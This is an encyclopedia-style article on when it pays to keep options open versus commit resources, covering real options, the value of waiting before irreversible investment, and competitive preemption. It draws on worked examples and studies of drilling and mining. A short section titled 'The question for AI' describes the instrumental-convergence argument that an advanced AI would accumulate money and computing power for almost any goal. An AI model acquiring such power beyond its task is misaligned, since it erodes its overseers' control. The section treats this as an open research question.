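# Flexibility or specialized commitment: when giving up options pays, and what this implies for AI agents

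## What is traded off between flexibility and specialized commitment?

In economics and the study of decisions, flexibility is the ability to respond when circumstances change. Commitment gives up some of that ability in exchange for doing one thing better, sooner or more cheaply. Anyone who controls a resource with several possible uses faces this choice. A farmer with money in the bank can buy a combine harvester, a dairy herd or a neighbour's field, but after buying the combine, the farmer has a machine that does very little besides harvest grain. Biologists study a version of the same choice in species that eat many foods or only one, and engineers face it when they design a chip to run any program or just one kind of arithmetic.

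A general-purpose resource is useful for many goals. Money is the standard example, and energy and computing power are others. A specialized design or allocation does better at a narrow range of tasks and worse outside it. *The Role of Flexibility in the Design, Acquisition, and Use of Durable Inputs* (Lev, 1984), a dissertation on how firms choose machinery and buildings, treats flexibility as an instrumental goal, which a firm wants only so far as it helps with profit or the firm's other goals. Equipment that adapts to many conditions fits any one of them less well, so a firm that kept as much flexibility as it could would usually serve its goals badly.

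### When to act and what to build

People use the word "flexible" about two different decisions, one about design and one about timing. *Investments in Flexible Production Capacity* (He and Pindyck, 1989) gives the example of an electric utility that can build a plant that burns coal, a plant that burns oil or, for more money, a plant that burns either. Choosing among these plants is a decision about design. Choosing whether to build this year or in five years, when fuel prices may be clearer, is a decision about timing, and it arises for all three plants. The two decisions are separate, since the utility could wait years and then build a single-fuel plant, or build the dual-fuel plant tomorrow.

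Investment theorists describe both decisions in terms of real options. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make, expand, delay or abandon a physical or organizational investment. *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management* (Trigeorgis and Reuer, 2017) lists the option to defer an investment separately from the option to switch between inputs, products or suppliers. A utility that builds the dual-fuel plant gives up the option to defer, which it would have kept by waiting, and gains an option to switch.

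The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of 10 or nothing has an expected value of 5. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that scales a payoff down for each period of delay. At a factor of 0.9 per year, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 today if it comes in one year and 8.1 if it comes in two. Sunk cost is the part of an expense that the spender cannot recover if plans change, and an investment is irreversible to the extent that its cost is sunk. Option value is the extra expected value of being able to decide later, with more information, instead of now.

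Both cautious and bold people may want to keep their options open. Lev points out that the most cautious investors and the boldest ones often hold the largest shares of their wealth in liquid assets, which can be turned back into money easily and cheaply. Cautious investors are preparing for emergencies, while bold ones want to be able to act quickly on an opportunity, so an outsider can't tell them apart by their holdings alone.

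### Narrow and irreversible are different properties

Specialization concerns how many uses a thing has, while irreversibility concerns how much of the money spent on it can be recovered. The two often occur together, which is probably why people confuse them, but either can occur without the other.

An airliner is good for little besides carrying passengers, but an airline that regrets buying one can sell it, because many other airlines fly the same models and the aircraft can be flown to its buyer. The dual-fuel power plant is the opposite case. It is the most flexible of the three plants, but its concrete and boilers are as hard to move as a coal plant's. He and Pindyck assume that their firm can never disinvest from any capital, flexible or not.

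Lev distinguishes use flexibility, the ability to run what one already owns in different ways, from adjustment flexibility, the ability to change what one owns by selling, buying or rebuilding. A hospital with easily altered interiors has use flexibility, since it can respond to a change in its patients without a new building. The two can conflict because use flexibility often takes a larger investment, which ties up more money in the building.

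Ghemawat and Delsol (1998), in *Commitment versus Flexibility*, make a related distinction between resources tied to one firm and resources tied to one usage, and note that neither tie always implies the other. An airliner is tied to one usage but not to any particular firm.

How much money does come back, in practice? Kermani and Ma (2022), in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, collected estimates from American companies that reorganized under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code between 2000 and 2018. The law requires such a company to report what its assets would fetch in a liquidation, and specialist appraisers commonly supply the figures. In the average industry, plant and equipment would bring 35% of book value, which is cost less depreciation. The range runs from over 60% in transportation services to under 10% in personal services. (Payne, Mann and Sloan challenged the data set's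 figures for intangible assets in 2026; the figures above are for physical ones.)

Kermani and Ma find that an industry recovers less when its assets are costly to transport, heavily customized or quick to wear out, and that these traits account for nearly 40% of the variation in recovery between industries. Only customization concerns how narrow an asset's uses are. A building, for example, may suit a hundred possible tenants but still can't be moved to a city where tenants are plentiful.

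### Two machines

Suppose a workshop must buy one of two machines before it learns whether its customers will want task A or task B. The specialized machine earns 10 on task A and nothing on task B. The general machine earns 6 on either. Each costs 5 and wears out after one season of work.

If customers want task A with probability *p*, the specialized machine earns 10*p* on average and the general machine earns 6 for certain. The machines have the same price, so the specialized one is better when 10*p* is greater than 6, or *p* is greater than 0.6. This threshold is the general machine's earnings divided by the specialized machine's earnings in its favoured task. If the general machine earned 9, the workshop would need to be more than 90% sure of task A before specializing. A risk-averse workshop would require a probability somewhat above the threshold, because the general machine's earnings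 are certain.

The same arithmetic applies without uncertainty. If the workshop knew that task A would fill 70% of its seasons and task B the other 30%, and had to use the same type of machine throughout, *p* would be a share of time. The general machine's advantage depends on the owner knowing which task customers want when setting it up. If the owner had to set it up for task A before finding out, it would earn 6 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, which is worse than the specialized machine at every probability above zero. Lev concludes from earlier models of this kind that flexibility becomes more valuable as the amount of uncertainty that will clear up before the next decision increases, and that uncertainty that persists can favour the rigid choice.

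Now suppose the general machine arrives set up for task A, and retooling it for task B costs 2. It then earns 6 on task A but only 4 on task B. The comparison becomes 10*p* against 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*). The switching cost makes the general machine less valuable, so the threshold for choosing the specialized machine falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

The specialized machine may also be able to switch tasks. If the workshop can rebuild it for 8 and then earn 10 on task B, a wrong guess nets 2 instead of nothing, and the threshold is again 0.5. If rebuilding costs 4 or less, the specialized machine is at least as good as the general one, whatever the probability of task A.

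Resale works the same way. If the owner of an idle specialized machine can sell it for an amount *r*, the machine is worth 10*p* + *r*(1 − *p*), and it beats the general machine when *p* exceeds (6 − *r*)/(10 − *r*). The table applies this to the price of 5, using recovery rates near those Kermani and Ma report, with the two extremes for comparison.

| Share of the price recovered | Resale value | Specialized machine is better when *p* exceeds |
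|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 10% (about the lowest industry) | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 35% (average industry) | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 60% (about the highest industry) | 3.00 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 0.20 |

If a workshop can recover the full price of its machine, it should specialize in task A even when task B is three times as likely. A good second-hand market provides much of the protection that a general machine would otherwise provide. Trigeorgis and Reuer point out that a firm that can easily resell what it commits also has less need to wait for further signs of demand. However, a workshop may want to sell at the same time as everyone else in its trade. Kermani and Ma find that recovery rates rise by about 1.5 percentage points for every 10 points of industry sales growth, which is small compared with the differences between industries.

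Another option is to own a specialized machine for each task. Ignoring resale, the pair always earns 10, which is 4 more than the general machine, so the second machine is worth buying at a price below 4 but not at 5. He and Pindyck build this limit into their model by assuming that a unit of flexible capital costs more than a unit of any one specialized kind but less than one unit of each together. If a full set of specialized units were cheaper, there would be little reason to buy the flexible one.

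### Stigler's plant

The economist George Stigler observed in a 1939 article on short-run production that a plant sure to make X units a week will have lower costs at that output than one built to be "passably efficient from X/2 to 2X units per week" (quoted in Weiss, 2001, *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries*). The flexible plant gives up the lowest cost at one output in exchange for tolerable costs across a range of outputs.

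A plant with the lowest costs at the average level of demand can still have higher average costs when demand varies, as some invented figures show. A rigid plant makes goods for 5 each at 100 units a week, but for 9 each at 50 or 150 units. A flexible plant makes them for 6 each at 100 units and 7 each at 50 or 150. If orders hold steady at 100 units, the rigid plant costs 500 a week and the flexible one 600. If orders alternate between 50 and 150, average output is still 100, but the rigid plant costs an average of 900 a week and the flexible one 700.

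Stigler's firm knows all its future orders in advance, so variation in orders is enough to make flexibility pay, even without uncertainty. Lev makes explicit that this result assumes both plants reach their lowest cost at the same output. Without that assumption, a wider spread of orders can favour the plant that Stigler would call less flexible. Lev's own model therefore lets the buyer choose both the output at which cost is lowest and how fast costs climb on either side of it.

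Stigler was also writing about quantities of output, whereas the two machines differ in the tasks they can do. *Costs and the Size of Plants and Firms* (1943), by a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research, distinguishes three kinds of flexibility that a plant's owner may want: reasonable costs through daily or seasonal swings in output, an easy way to expand and contract over the years, and the ability to change to a somewhat different product. General-purpose machinery provides the third, and the committee credits Stigler only with the first two. Its extreme example of a plant that could not change products is Ford's Model T factory, which also showed how far costs may fall when a manufacturer gives up that ability.

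The committee also describes firms that gained flexibility by combining specialized parts. Hydroelectric plants were expensive to own but inexpensive to run, and steam plants were the opposite. A utility could do best by using water power for its steady load and steam for its peaks. Neither type of plant was cheapest at every level of demand, but together they could handle the whole range.

Storage is another substitute for a flexible plant, if the product can be stored cheaply. Weiss compared 299 American manufacturing industries from 1962 to 1989, counting an industry as flexible if its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) rose little with output. Food manufacturers were more flexible than the rest. Weiss suggests this may be because food is perishable, and a firm that cannot store its output cheaply has to adjust production to demand.

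### The question for AI

Arguments about the risks of advanced AI often start with the value of flexibility. They treat keeping options open and gaining general-purpose power, such as money and computing capacity, as useful for almost any goal an agent might have, a thesis called instrumental convergence. But using resources for a goal usually means committing them. The workshop earns nothing on either task until it turns its 5 into a machine, and an hour of computing spent on one problem can't be spent on another.

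It is an open question whether, and when, an AI that pursued a goal efficiently would convert general-purpose power into specialized means instead of keeping it. The answer should depend largely on how sure the agent is of its goal and of the means to it. How much it would lose by waiting and how likely a rival is to act first also matter.

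## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible investment?

The workshop with the two machines had to buy before it knew what its customers wanted, but many investors can wait. Although they earn nothing from the investment in the meantime, they may discover that it would be a mistake while they can still avoid spending money they can't get back.

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that an owner could develop now or later, when people would know more about its value as wilderness. An owner who waits can still build later, but an owner who builds can't restore the wilderness if it turns out to be valuable. A planner who compares only the expected benefits of development and preservation overlooks this asymmetry and develops too readily, even if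 the planner is not averse to risk. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in another 1974 article and called it the irreversibility effect.

The extra value of staying undecided is called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If no new information will arrive, waiting only postpones the same uncertain decision.

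Irreversibility can also be a reason not to wait. If a government delays a limit on pollution, factories avoid the sunk cost of filters they may not need, but the pollution may ruin a lake for good. The OECD notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy may be irreversible. The government then has to compare the two possible losses rather than simply choose whichever option looks more cautious.

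### A factory that can wait a year

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a small example. A firm can build a factory for 800 that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for 100 today. Next year the price will move to 150 or 50, with equal chance, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

If the firm builds now, it sells a widget for 100 this year and expects to sell one for 100 in every later year. At 10% interest, those later sales are worth 1,000 today, so the factory is worth 1,100. Subtracting the cost of 800 leaves a net present value of 300. The rule in most business textbooks is to invest whenever this value is positive.

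Suppose the firm waits a year. If the price rises to 150, the factory will be worth 1,650, and the firm will build it for a gain of 850. If the price falls to 50, the factory will be worth only 550, and the firm will keep its money. The expected gain is half of 850, or 425, which is worth 386 today. Waiting is therefore worth 86 more than building now, and this difference is the option value of waiting.

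The 86 combines one loss and two gains from waiting. The firm loses this year's sale of 100. It gains 72.7 in today's money by paying the 800 a year later. It also gains 113.6 in today's money because, in the half of cases where the price falls, it avoids spending 800 on a factory worth only 550. Only this last amount is quasi-option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense, because a firm that committed today to building next year, whatever the price, would also get the other two. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the environmental concept relates to the one in investment theory. In the widget example, quasi-option value is 27.3 higher than the investment-theory value of 86, which also counts the lost sale of 100 and the 72.7 saved by paying later.

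The size of the possible gain doesn't affect whether the firm should wait. If the good price were 200 instead of 150, building now and waiting would each be worth 250 more, so waiting would still be better by 86. If the bad price were 30 instead of 50, that advantage would grow to 186. The firm would build after good news anyway, so waiting helps only if the news is bad.

If the factory is cheaper, the firm loses less when the price falls. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than about 642. At a cost of 620, for example, building now would leave the firm 20 behind if the price fell, but waiting a year to avoid that risk would cost it more in lost sales than the protection is worth.

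With the cost back at 800, building now has a positive net present value whenever the probability of a price rise is above 20%, but waiting is better unless that probability is above 88%. Between 20% and 88%, a manager who follows the textbook rule builds too early.

The case for waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk. Pindyck supposes that the firm can remove all the risk from the factory's earnings by selling widgets in advance on a futures market. Building now is then worth 300 for certain instead of 300 on average, and waiting is still better. If the firm had to build now or never, it should build.

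### How far above cost?

Real prices keep changing after one year. McDonald and Siegel (1986) solved the problem for a project whose value never stops changing and an investment opportunity that never expires. The project's value, *V*, is the present value of everything it would earn if the investor built it today. In each short period, *V* changes by a random percentage whose average and spread are constant. The investor can pay a fixed cost *I* to build the project at any time, but cannot recover that cost.

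The best policy is to invest as soon as *V* reaches a threshold *V\**:

*V\** = *I* × β/(β − 1)

where

β = 1/2 − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √{[(*r* − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2*r*/σ²}

Here *r* is the risk-free interest rate and σ is the project's volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in its value. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly return that an owner of the finished project receives but a waiting investor does not. For an apartment building, it is the net rent as a share of the building's value. Formally, it is the total return that investors require from the project minus the expected growth of *V*.

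The number β measures how heavily the investor must discount a payoff received only when *V* reaches a target *V\**. One dollar payable at that moment is worth (*V*/*V\**)^β dollars today, a discount factor that accounts for the random delay. An investor who waits for the target receives *V\** − *I* on reaching it, so the opportunity is worth (*V\** − *I*) × (*V*/*V\**)^β today. Raising the target by a dollar increases the payoff by a fraction 1/(*V\** − *I*) but reduces the discount factor by a fraction β/*V\**. These fractions are equal at the best target, and solving for it gives the rule.

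Suppose a project costs 1 and is worth 1 today, and β is 2. Investing immediately gains nothing. Waiting until the project is worth 1.5 makes the opportunity worth 0.5 × 0.444, or 0.22. Waiting until it is worth 2 gives 1 × 0.25, or 0.25, and waiting until it is worth 3 gives 0.22 again. So a project that would only break even today is worth a quarter of its cost to someone who can choose when to start it.

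Pindyck derives the same rule by valuing the opportunity to invest as if it were a stock option. This method requires a traded asset whose price moves exactly with the project's value. If no such asset exists, a rule of the same form holds with the investor's own discount rate in place of *r*, but there is little theoretical basis for choosing that rate.

The table shows the threshold for several combinations, calculated from the formula.

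| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | β | Invest when value reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 times cost |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 times cost |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 times cost |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.4 times cost |
| 4% | 2% | 20% | 1.41 | 3.4 times cost |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | 1.56 | 2.8 times cost |

Pindyck calls volatility of 20% conservative for many projects, and even at that level the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Greater volatility raises this threshold because it makes both large gains and large losses more likely, and an investor who has not yet paid can invest if the project's value rises and avoid the loss if it falls. The opportunity to invest therefore becomes more valuable, but the investor becomes slower to use it. Pindyck sees this in the oil industry of the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell but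 became harder to predict. Companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them.

A higher payout rate lowers the threshold because the investor gives up more income by waiting. If the payout rate were zero, the investor would never have a reason to invest, because the opportunity would grow in value as fast as the project itself. When the rate is very high, the threshold falls almost to the cost, so the textbook rule is nearly right.

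A higher interest rate can make an investor more or less willing to wait, depending on what else changes with it. In the table, a rise from 4% to 8% increases the threshold from 2.0 to 2.8, because the investor can put off paying the cost and earn interest on the money. This calculation holds the payout rate fixed, as Pindyck does. The earlier working paper, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982), instead holds the project's growth rate fixed and assumes that investors are indifferent to risk. The rise in interest then raises the payout rate as well, and the threshold falls from 2.0 to about 1.6 with the same numbers.

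If the project could suddenly become worthless, perhaps because a rival brings out something better, that risk works like this second kind of rise in the interest rate. With a 4% chance each year, the threshold is again about 1.6. McDonald and Siegel also show that the opportunity to invest can keep some value when the project's prospects are poor. With volatility of about 14% and interest of 2%, the opportunity to invest in a break-even project whose value is expected to shrink by 5% a year is still worth 6.3 cents per dollar of cost.

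McDonald and Siegel apply the argument to a canal that the government might build through Everglades National Park. The cost includes the recreation visitors would lose, and this too may change over time. When both benefit and cost are uncertain, the government should build only when the ratio of benefit to cost is far enough above one.

### Do firms wait?

Oil drilling is a good test of the theory because the cost of a well can't be recovered once it is drilled, and the oil will still be there next year if the company waits. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, Kellogg (2014) compared drilling in Texas with the swings that traders expected in the price of oil. These expectations can be inferred from the prices of options on oil futures, which rise when traders expect larger swings. Kellogg studied fields with a single operator and fitted a model in which the firm repeatedly chooses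 between drilling and waiting.

Drilling responded to expected volatility about as much as it would if firms were following the best policy. Because the theory predicts the size of the response as well as its direction, this is stronger evidence than a finding that uncertainty discourages investment, which could have many causes. Kellogg also found that a firm that ignored changes in volatility would lose an economically significant amount, and that traders' expectations explained drilling better than measures based on past prices. Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, found a significant negative effect of oil-price uncertainty on American drilling in weekly data since 2012, after fracking had changed the industry.

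Gold mines provide a test of decisions to stop as well as to start, since an owner can close a mine when gold is cheap and reopen it later. Because both steps cost money, the owner should keep an open mine running at some prices that would not justify reopening a closed one. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect persists after its cause has gone.

Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. They counted 86 closures that owners blamed on the gold price, excluding those due to strikes, floods or exhausted ore, and 10 reopenings. As gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. Gold then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened.

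With other conditions at their average, a mine that was open the year before had a 91.5% chance of being open, compared with 16.0% for a mine that was closed. A $10 increase in the gold price raised these chances only to 92.8% and 18.3%.

Persistence alone is weak support for the theory, since stubborn or inattentive managers would produce it too. Moel and Tufano acknowledge that anything that makes managers reluctant to close a mine can enter the model as a closing cost. The effect of volatility is stronger evidence, because an owner who only recalculated the mine's net present value each year would ignore volatility. When volatility was one standard deviation above its average, an open mine's chance of staying open rose to 94.0%. For closed mines, the estimated effect was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few reopenings. Moel and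 Tufano also used the cost of building the mine and whether it was underground as proxies for the cost of closing and reopening it. Neither had a clear effect, and they think both were probably poor measures.

Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, studied $107.9 billion of natural gas projects, including wells that companies could have drilled but didn't. Peers' actions were as important in explaining a company's decisions as volatility and the other standard variables. In McDonald and Siegel's model, firms learn simply by waiting, but a gas company may get some of its information from a neighbour's well.

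### Rough rules lose little

Few managers compute β, but many use a hurdle rate, the minimum expected rate of return they require to approve a project. They often set it well above their cost of capital. McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, cites a survey in which 23% of responding companies used discount rates above 19%. By the textbook rule, these companies turn down good projects. McDonald asked whether the high rates might roughly account for the value of waiting.

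If a project has a discount rate of 12%, no expected growth and 30% volatility, and risk-free interest is 8%, it is best to invest once the project is worth 1.63 times its cost. A company with a hurdle rate of 20% would invest at almost the same point, 1.67 times cost. If the project's discount rate is 5% instead, the company would wait until the project is worth 4.0 times its cost, although the best threshold is 2.96. By McDonald's figures, it would still keep at least 90% of the opportunity's value, as it would with any threshold between 1.91 and 5.52.

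In the cases McDonald examined, using a fixed hurdle rate generally captured at least half of the option's value, and often as much as 90%. Investing once a project's value reached 1.5 times its cost did similarly well. The more the option is worth, the less sensitive its value is to mistakes in the investment threshold. Waiting too long usually loses less than investing too soon, and the worst policy is to invest as soon as a project breaks even.

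The same hurdle can't suit every project. If a project's discount rate is 20%, a 20% hurdle means investing at break-even, which gives up all the value of waiting. McDonald adds that the range of good thresholds would be narrower if earnings tended to return to a normal level after a shock, rather than wandering without limit. A rule that keeps most of the value can still forgo a lot of money on a large project, so McDonald's result does not contradict Kellogg's finding that firms gain from responding to volatility.

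### Projects that nobody stops

All these calculations assume that the investor will walk away after bad news. The widget firm can do so easily because it hasn't started anything. But many investments come in stages. A company pays for research, then a trial, then a factory, and intends to quit if any stage disappoints.

Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that dividing a large investment into smaller payments adds flexibility only if the company can quit partway. They also argue that companies find quitting very hard, because a failed test seldom proves that a project is hopeless. Engineers who miss a target may reach it with another year's work, and a product that one group of customers rejects may appeal to another. Unlike a financial option, a research project usually has no expiry date or market price beyond its managers' influence, and those managers have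 their own reasons to ask for more time.

The problem is worst where a company learns by working on the project, which Adner and Levinthal call "act and see" as opposed to "wait and see". The company keeps finding uses and approaches that nobody had in mind at the start, and each is a reason to continue.

In the widget factory example, waiting is worth 386 only if the firm never builds after a fall in price. But during the year its managers might become attached to the plan and sometimes build anyway. If they build more than about three-quarters of the time when the price falls, waiting is worth less than the 300 from building at once.

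Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the goal, the market and the deadline in advance. They admit that a company that sticks to its original criteria may abandon a valuable discovery along with the failed project.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow replied in the same issue, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, that quitting is only one kind of flexibility. A company can also change a project's scale or direction, or design it from the start for other uses. They object to rigid criteria because managers write them when they know least, and what a company learns later should change its idea of success. Companies can stop a bad project in other ways, such as changing its leadership, publicly capping its budget or having someone other than its initiator evaluate it. On this view, runaway projects are failures of management rather than of real options theory.

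McGrath and colleagues' main example is a company that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places, assuming that millions of devices would soon use the technology. McGrath helped the team redesign the plan around small markets where customers would pay to solve a problem they already had. The company later dropped the separate venture and folded the work into an existing business. McGrath and colleagues say this was easier because the company had sunk less money into the venture. This is a single case, reported by someone who took part in it.

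Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics were treating a strategic trade-off as an implementation problem. They seem right on this point. A company that lets its criteria change as it learns will keep more of its discoveries, but it also gives supporters of a failing project more arguments for continuing it. Better management can reduce this trade-off but not remove it. Twenty years later, Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024), in *Real Options*, still described the strategic value and appropriate use of real options as unsettled.

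The gold mines provide some evidence on how organizations affect the decision to stop. In one of Moel and Tufano's estimates, an open mine had a 65.0% chance of staying open if its owner had several mines, but only 37.3% if it was the owner's only one. Owners were also more likely to keep a mine open when their other mines had low costs. Other mines in the same state or province mattered no more than distant ones, which suggests that shared processing plants don't explain the pattern. Moel and Tufano suspect that managers use profits from elsewhere in the company to put off an unpleasant closure.

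## When does it pay to commit before the uncertainty clears?

The widget firm did better by waiting because nobody else could build its factory, the news about prices was free, and construction took no time. Few investors have all three of these advantages.

### A rival may get there first

Suppose a rival will take the widget opportunity next year with probability *h*, unless the firm has already built. Waiting is worth 386(1 − *h*), while building now is worth 300, so building now is better once *h* exceeds about 22%. If the rival would move only after a price rise, which happens half the time, the threshold falls to an overall risk of about 11%.

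This assumes that building keeps the rival out. Suppose instead that the rival may enter whether or not the firm has built, and that its entry would push the price down to 50. Building now is then worth 300 − 500*h*, which falls faster than the value of waiting as *h* rises. If *h* is 50%, building is worth 50 and waiting is worth 193. The firm should wait to see whether the rival enters, as it would with other possible bad news.

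Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues, in *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, describe two simple ways to model competitors who take market share from a firm that waits. One treats expected entry as a higher running cost of waiting, and the other treats unexpected entry as a risk of a sudden drop in profit. Both favour earlier investment, but neither explains why the competitors enter when they do. Explaining that requires a model in which every firm chooses when to invest.

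### Does competition make firms invest sooner?

Leahy (1993) showed in *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium* that firms in a competitive industry may do best by following the same investment rule as a solitary firm that cannot influence prices. This can be true even if rivals destroy the value of waiting, although the two ideas seem to conflict.

Suppose a plant costs 100, interest is 4%, volatility is 20%, and earnings are not expected to grow. By McDonald and Siegel's formula, a firm with no competitors should build when the plant would earn 8 a year, which makes it worth 200. Firms in a competitive industry also build when a plant would earn 8, but their entry stops the price from rising further. Because the plant's earnings can then fall but never exceed 8, it is worth only 100. Competition lowers the value of waiting to build along with the value of owning a plant, so the price that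 triggers investment stays the same but the profit disappears.

Baldursson and Karatzas (1997) extended this result to much more general patterns of demand in *Irreversible investment and industry equilibrium*. They assume a very large number of tiny investors who take prices as given. Each investor can ignore all future investment in the industry and still choose the right moment to invest, although Baldursson and Karatzas admit that an investor with such beliefs is "a strange economic construct". In this equilibrium, investors make no pure profit and build exactly when a planner maximizing total benefit to society would.

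A large firm has another reason to hold back, because each new plant lowers the price of everything it already sells. *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) compares the cases in one model. If a 1% price rise reduces the quantity demanded by 2%, a monopolist waits for twice the competitive price, or earnings of 16 a year in the example above. Two equal firms would invest at 10.7 and ten at 8.4, under a rule Steven Grenadier derived in 2002. Rivals speed up investment here only because each firm bears a smaller part of the fall in price.

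In Grenadier's model, firms fix their investment plans at the start, and those plans can respond to demand but not to what other firms actually build. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, objected that a firm could invest a little sooner and take the growth its rivals were waiting for. When they let firms respond to one another, they found an equilibrium in which every firm invests at the competitive point and the option to delay is worth nothing.

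Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, found that this outcome is possible but not inevitable. If two firms each build whenever the price reaches a certain level, they fall into a "preemption trap", in which no investment earns more than it costs. They can do better if each firm's decision also depends on how much capacity both have. If one firm then builds extra, the other builds more too, so neither gains by building ahead of the other, and waiting keeps some of its value. The model has many such equilibria, so it can't predict how hard two particular firms will compete to build first.

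### Buying an advantage

An early investment can also change how rivals behave later. Kulatilaka and Perotti (1998), in *Strategic Growth Options*, argue that it may lead rivals to stay out of the market or make room for the early investor, now a stronger competitor. If this advantage is large, more uncertainty encourages early investment.

A standard textbook model shows why. When demand is at level *D*, a firm earns *D*²/4 if it is alone and *D*²/9 if it shares the market with an equal rival. If *D* is certain to be 6, keeping the rival out raises the firm's earnings from 4 to 9, a gain of 5. If *D* is equally likely to be 3 or 9, keeping the rival out raises average earnings from 5 to 11.25, a gain of 6.25. The average gain is larger under uncertainty because a boom adds more to it than a slump takes away.

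Such an advantage may not last. Novy-Marx first considers a market where demand never changes and machines never wear out. For each unit of capacity the leader builds, the follower builds about a quarter of a unit less, and ends up with 42% of the total. These figures again assume that demand falls by 2% when the price rises by 1%. But if demand grows or machines wear out, the firms keep competing for future sales. The follower then also has reason to build early, which makes the leader's overbuilding unprofitable. Novy-Marx accepts that moving first can be profitable for other reasons, such as when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

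A firm may be able to commit partially now and expand later. Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, gives an example with two firms in which equipment costs 0.5 per unit now and will cost either 0.1 or 0.9 later. A firm that must buy everything at once expects to earn 0.031 by committing now and 0.046 by waiting, so it waits. A firm that can split its purchase buys 0.05 units now and expands to 0.30 if the price falls. The small early purchase gives it an edge if the price rises, while giving up little flexibility. In Ruble's model, some early commitment always pays unless costs might rise enough to shut down the whole industry.

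### Some facts come only from investing

If the widget firm could learn next year's price only by selling widgets, waiting would merely delay its expected gain of 300 by a year, reducing the gain's present value to 273.

A small trial may be better than either waiting or building the whole factory. If a pilot plant reveals next year's price, the firm can spend up to 86 on it and still do better than by building at once. If the pilot costs 50, the plan is worth 336. Kort, Murto and Pawlina (2010) note in *Uncertainty and Stepwise Investment* that in models of research and development, staged investment is valuable mainly because each completed step provides information for the next decision. The gain depends on stopping after bad news, and Adner and Levinthal doubt that companies do this reliably.

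Learning can also encourage delay if the results are public. A gas company that can watch its neighbour's well may prefer to let the neighbour drill first. Early investment therefore pays best when the investor can keep what it learns to itself, or at least use it before others do.

### When building takes years

A firm that can build instantly can wait for good news and then start selling at once. If construction takes time, a firm that waits will miss some of the best sales.

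Suppose the widget factory takes a year to build. The firm pays 100 to start and 700 on completion, and it can abandon the project in between. If it starts now, it will learn the price just before the second payment. It will finish the factory if the price is 150 and abandon it if the price is 50, losing only the first 100. Starting now is worth 332 and waiting is worth 347, so waiting is still slightly better.

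If the future price becomes more uncertain, with an equal chance of 200 or zero, the average is still 100, but starting now is worth 582 and waiting is worth only 574. In the original example, where construction was instant and the firm paid all 800 at once, the same change would have increased the advantage of waiting from 86 to 336. The results differ because a firm that starts early can now limit its loss to the first payment, while a firm that waits misses a year of sales at the high price.

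*Corporate Investment Decisions with Switch Flexibility, Constraints, and Path-dependency* reports a similar effect in a larger model that includes construction delays, changes of scale and resale. Greater uncertainty can lead a firm to invest earlier when it can reverse much of what it does. High switching costs and wear on the equipment weaken or remove this effect.

### One large project or several steps

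Building a project all at once is often cheaper than building it in steps. Kort, Murto and Pawlina concluded that uncertainty makes building in steps less attractive. This contradicts the usual view that uncertainty favors steps because the firm can see how demand develops before it takes the next one.

In their model, a firm can build a whole project at a time of its choosing or build two parts at different times for a higher total cost. They calculate the largest cost ratio, *k*, at which the two steps are still worthwhile:

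*k* = [*sA*^(β−1) + (1 − *s*)*B*^(β−1)]^(1/(β−1))

Here *s* is the first step's share of the revenue, *A* is *s* divided by the first step's share of the cost, *B* is the same ratio for the second step, and β is the number from McDonald and Siegel's rule. Suppose the steps cost the same but the first brings in 70% of the revenue, so that *A* is 1.4 and *B* is 0.6. With interest of 5% and expected growth of 1.5%, the firm would pay 23% extra for separate steps if there were no uncertainty, 14% extra at a volatility of 20%, and 11% extra at a volatility of 40%.

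One explanation is that uncertainty makes firms reluctant to change what they are doing, and building in steps requires two costly changes while building all at once requires only one. Kort and colleagues also point out that as uncertainty grows, the values of both options approach the value of the finished project, so the difference between them shrinks. Slow growth in demand makes building in steps useful, because a firm that wants to build everything at once must then wait a long time.

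The result holds only if the firm can delay the large project. If it must choose between building everything today and building half today, greater uncertainty favours building half, as the usual view holds. Building everything together delays the better half a little and commits the firm to the weaker half much sooner. For example, at a 14% premium, where the two strategies are equally good, a firm that would build the whole project when demand reaches 100 would build the better half alone at 81 and the weaker half at 190.

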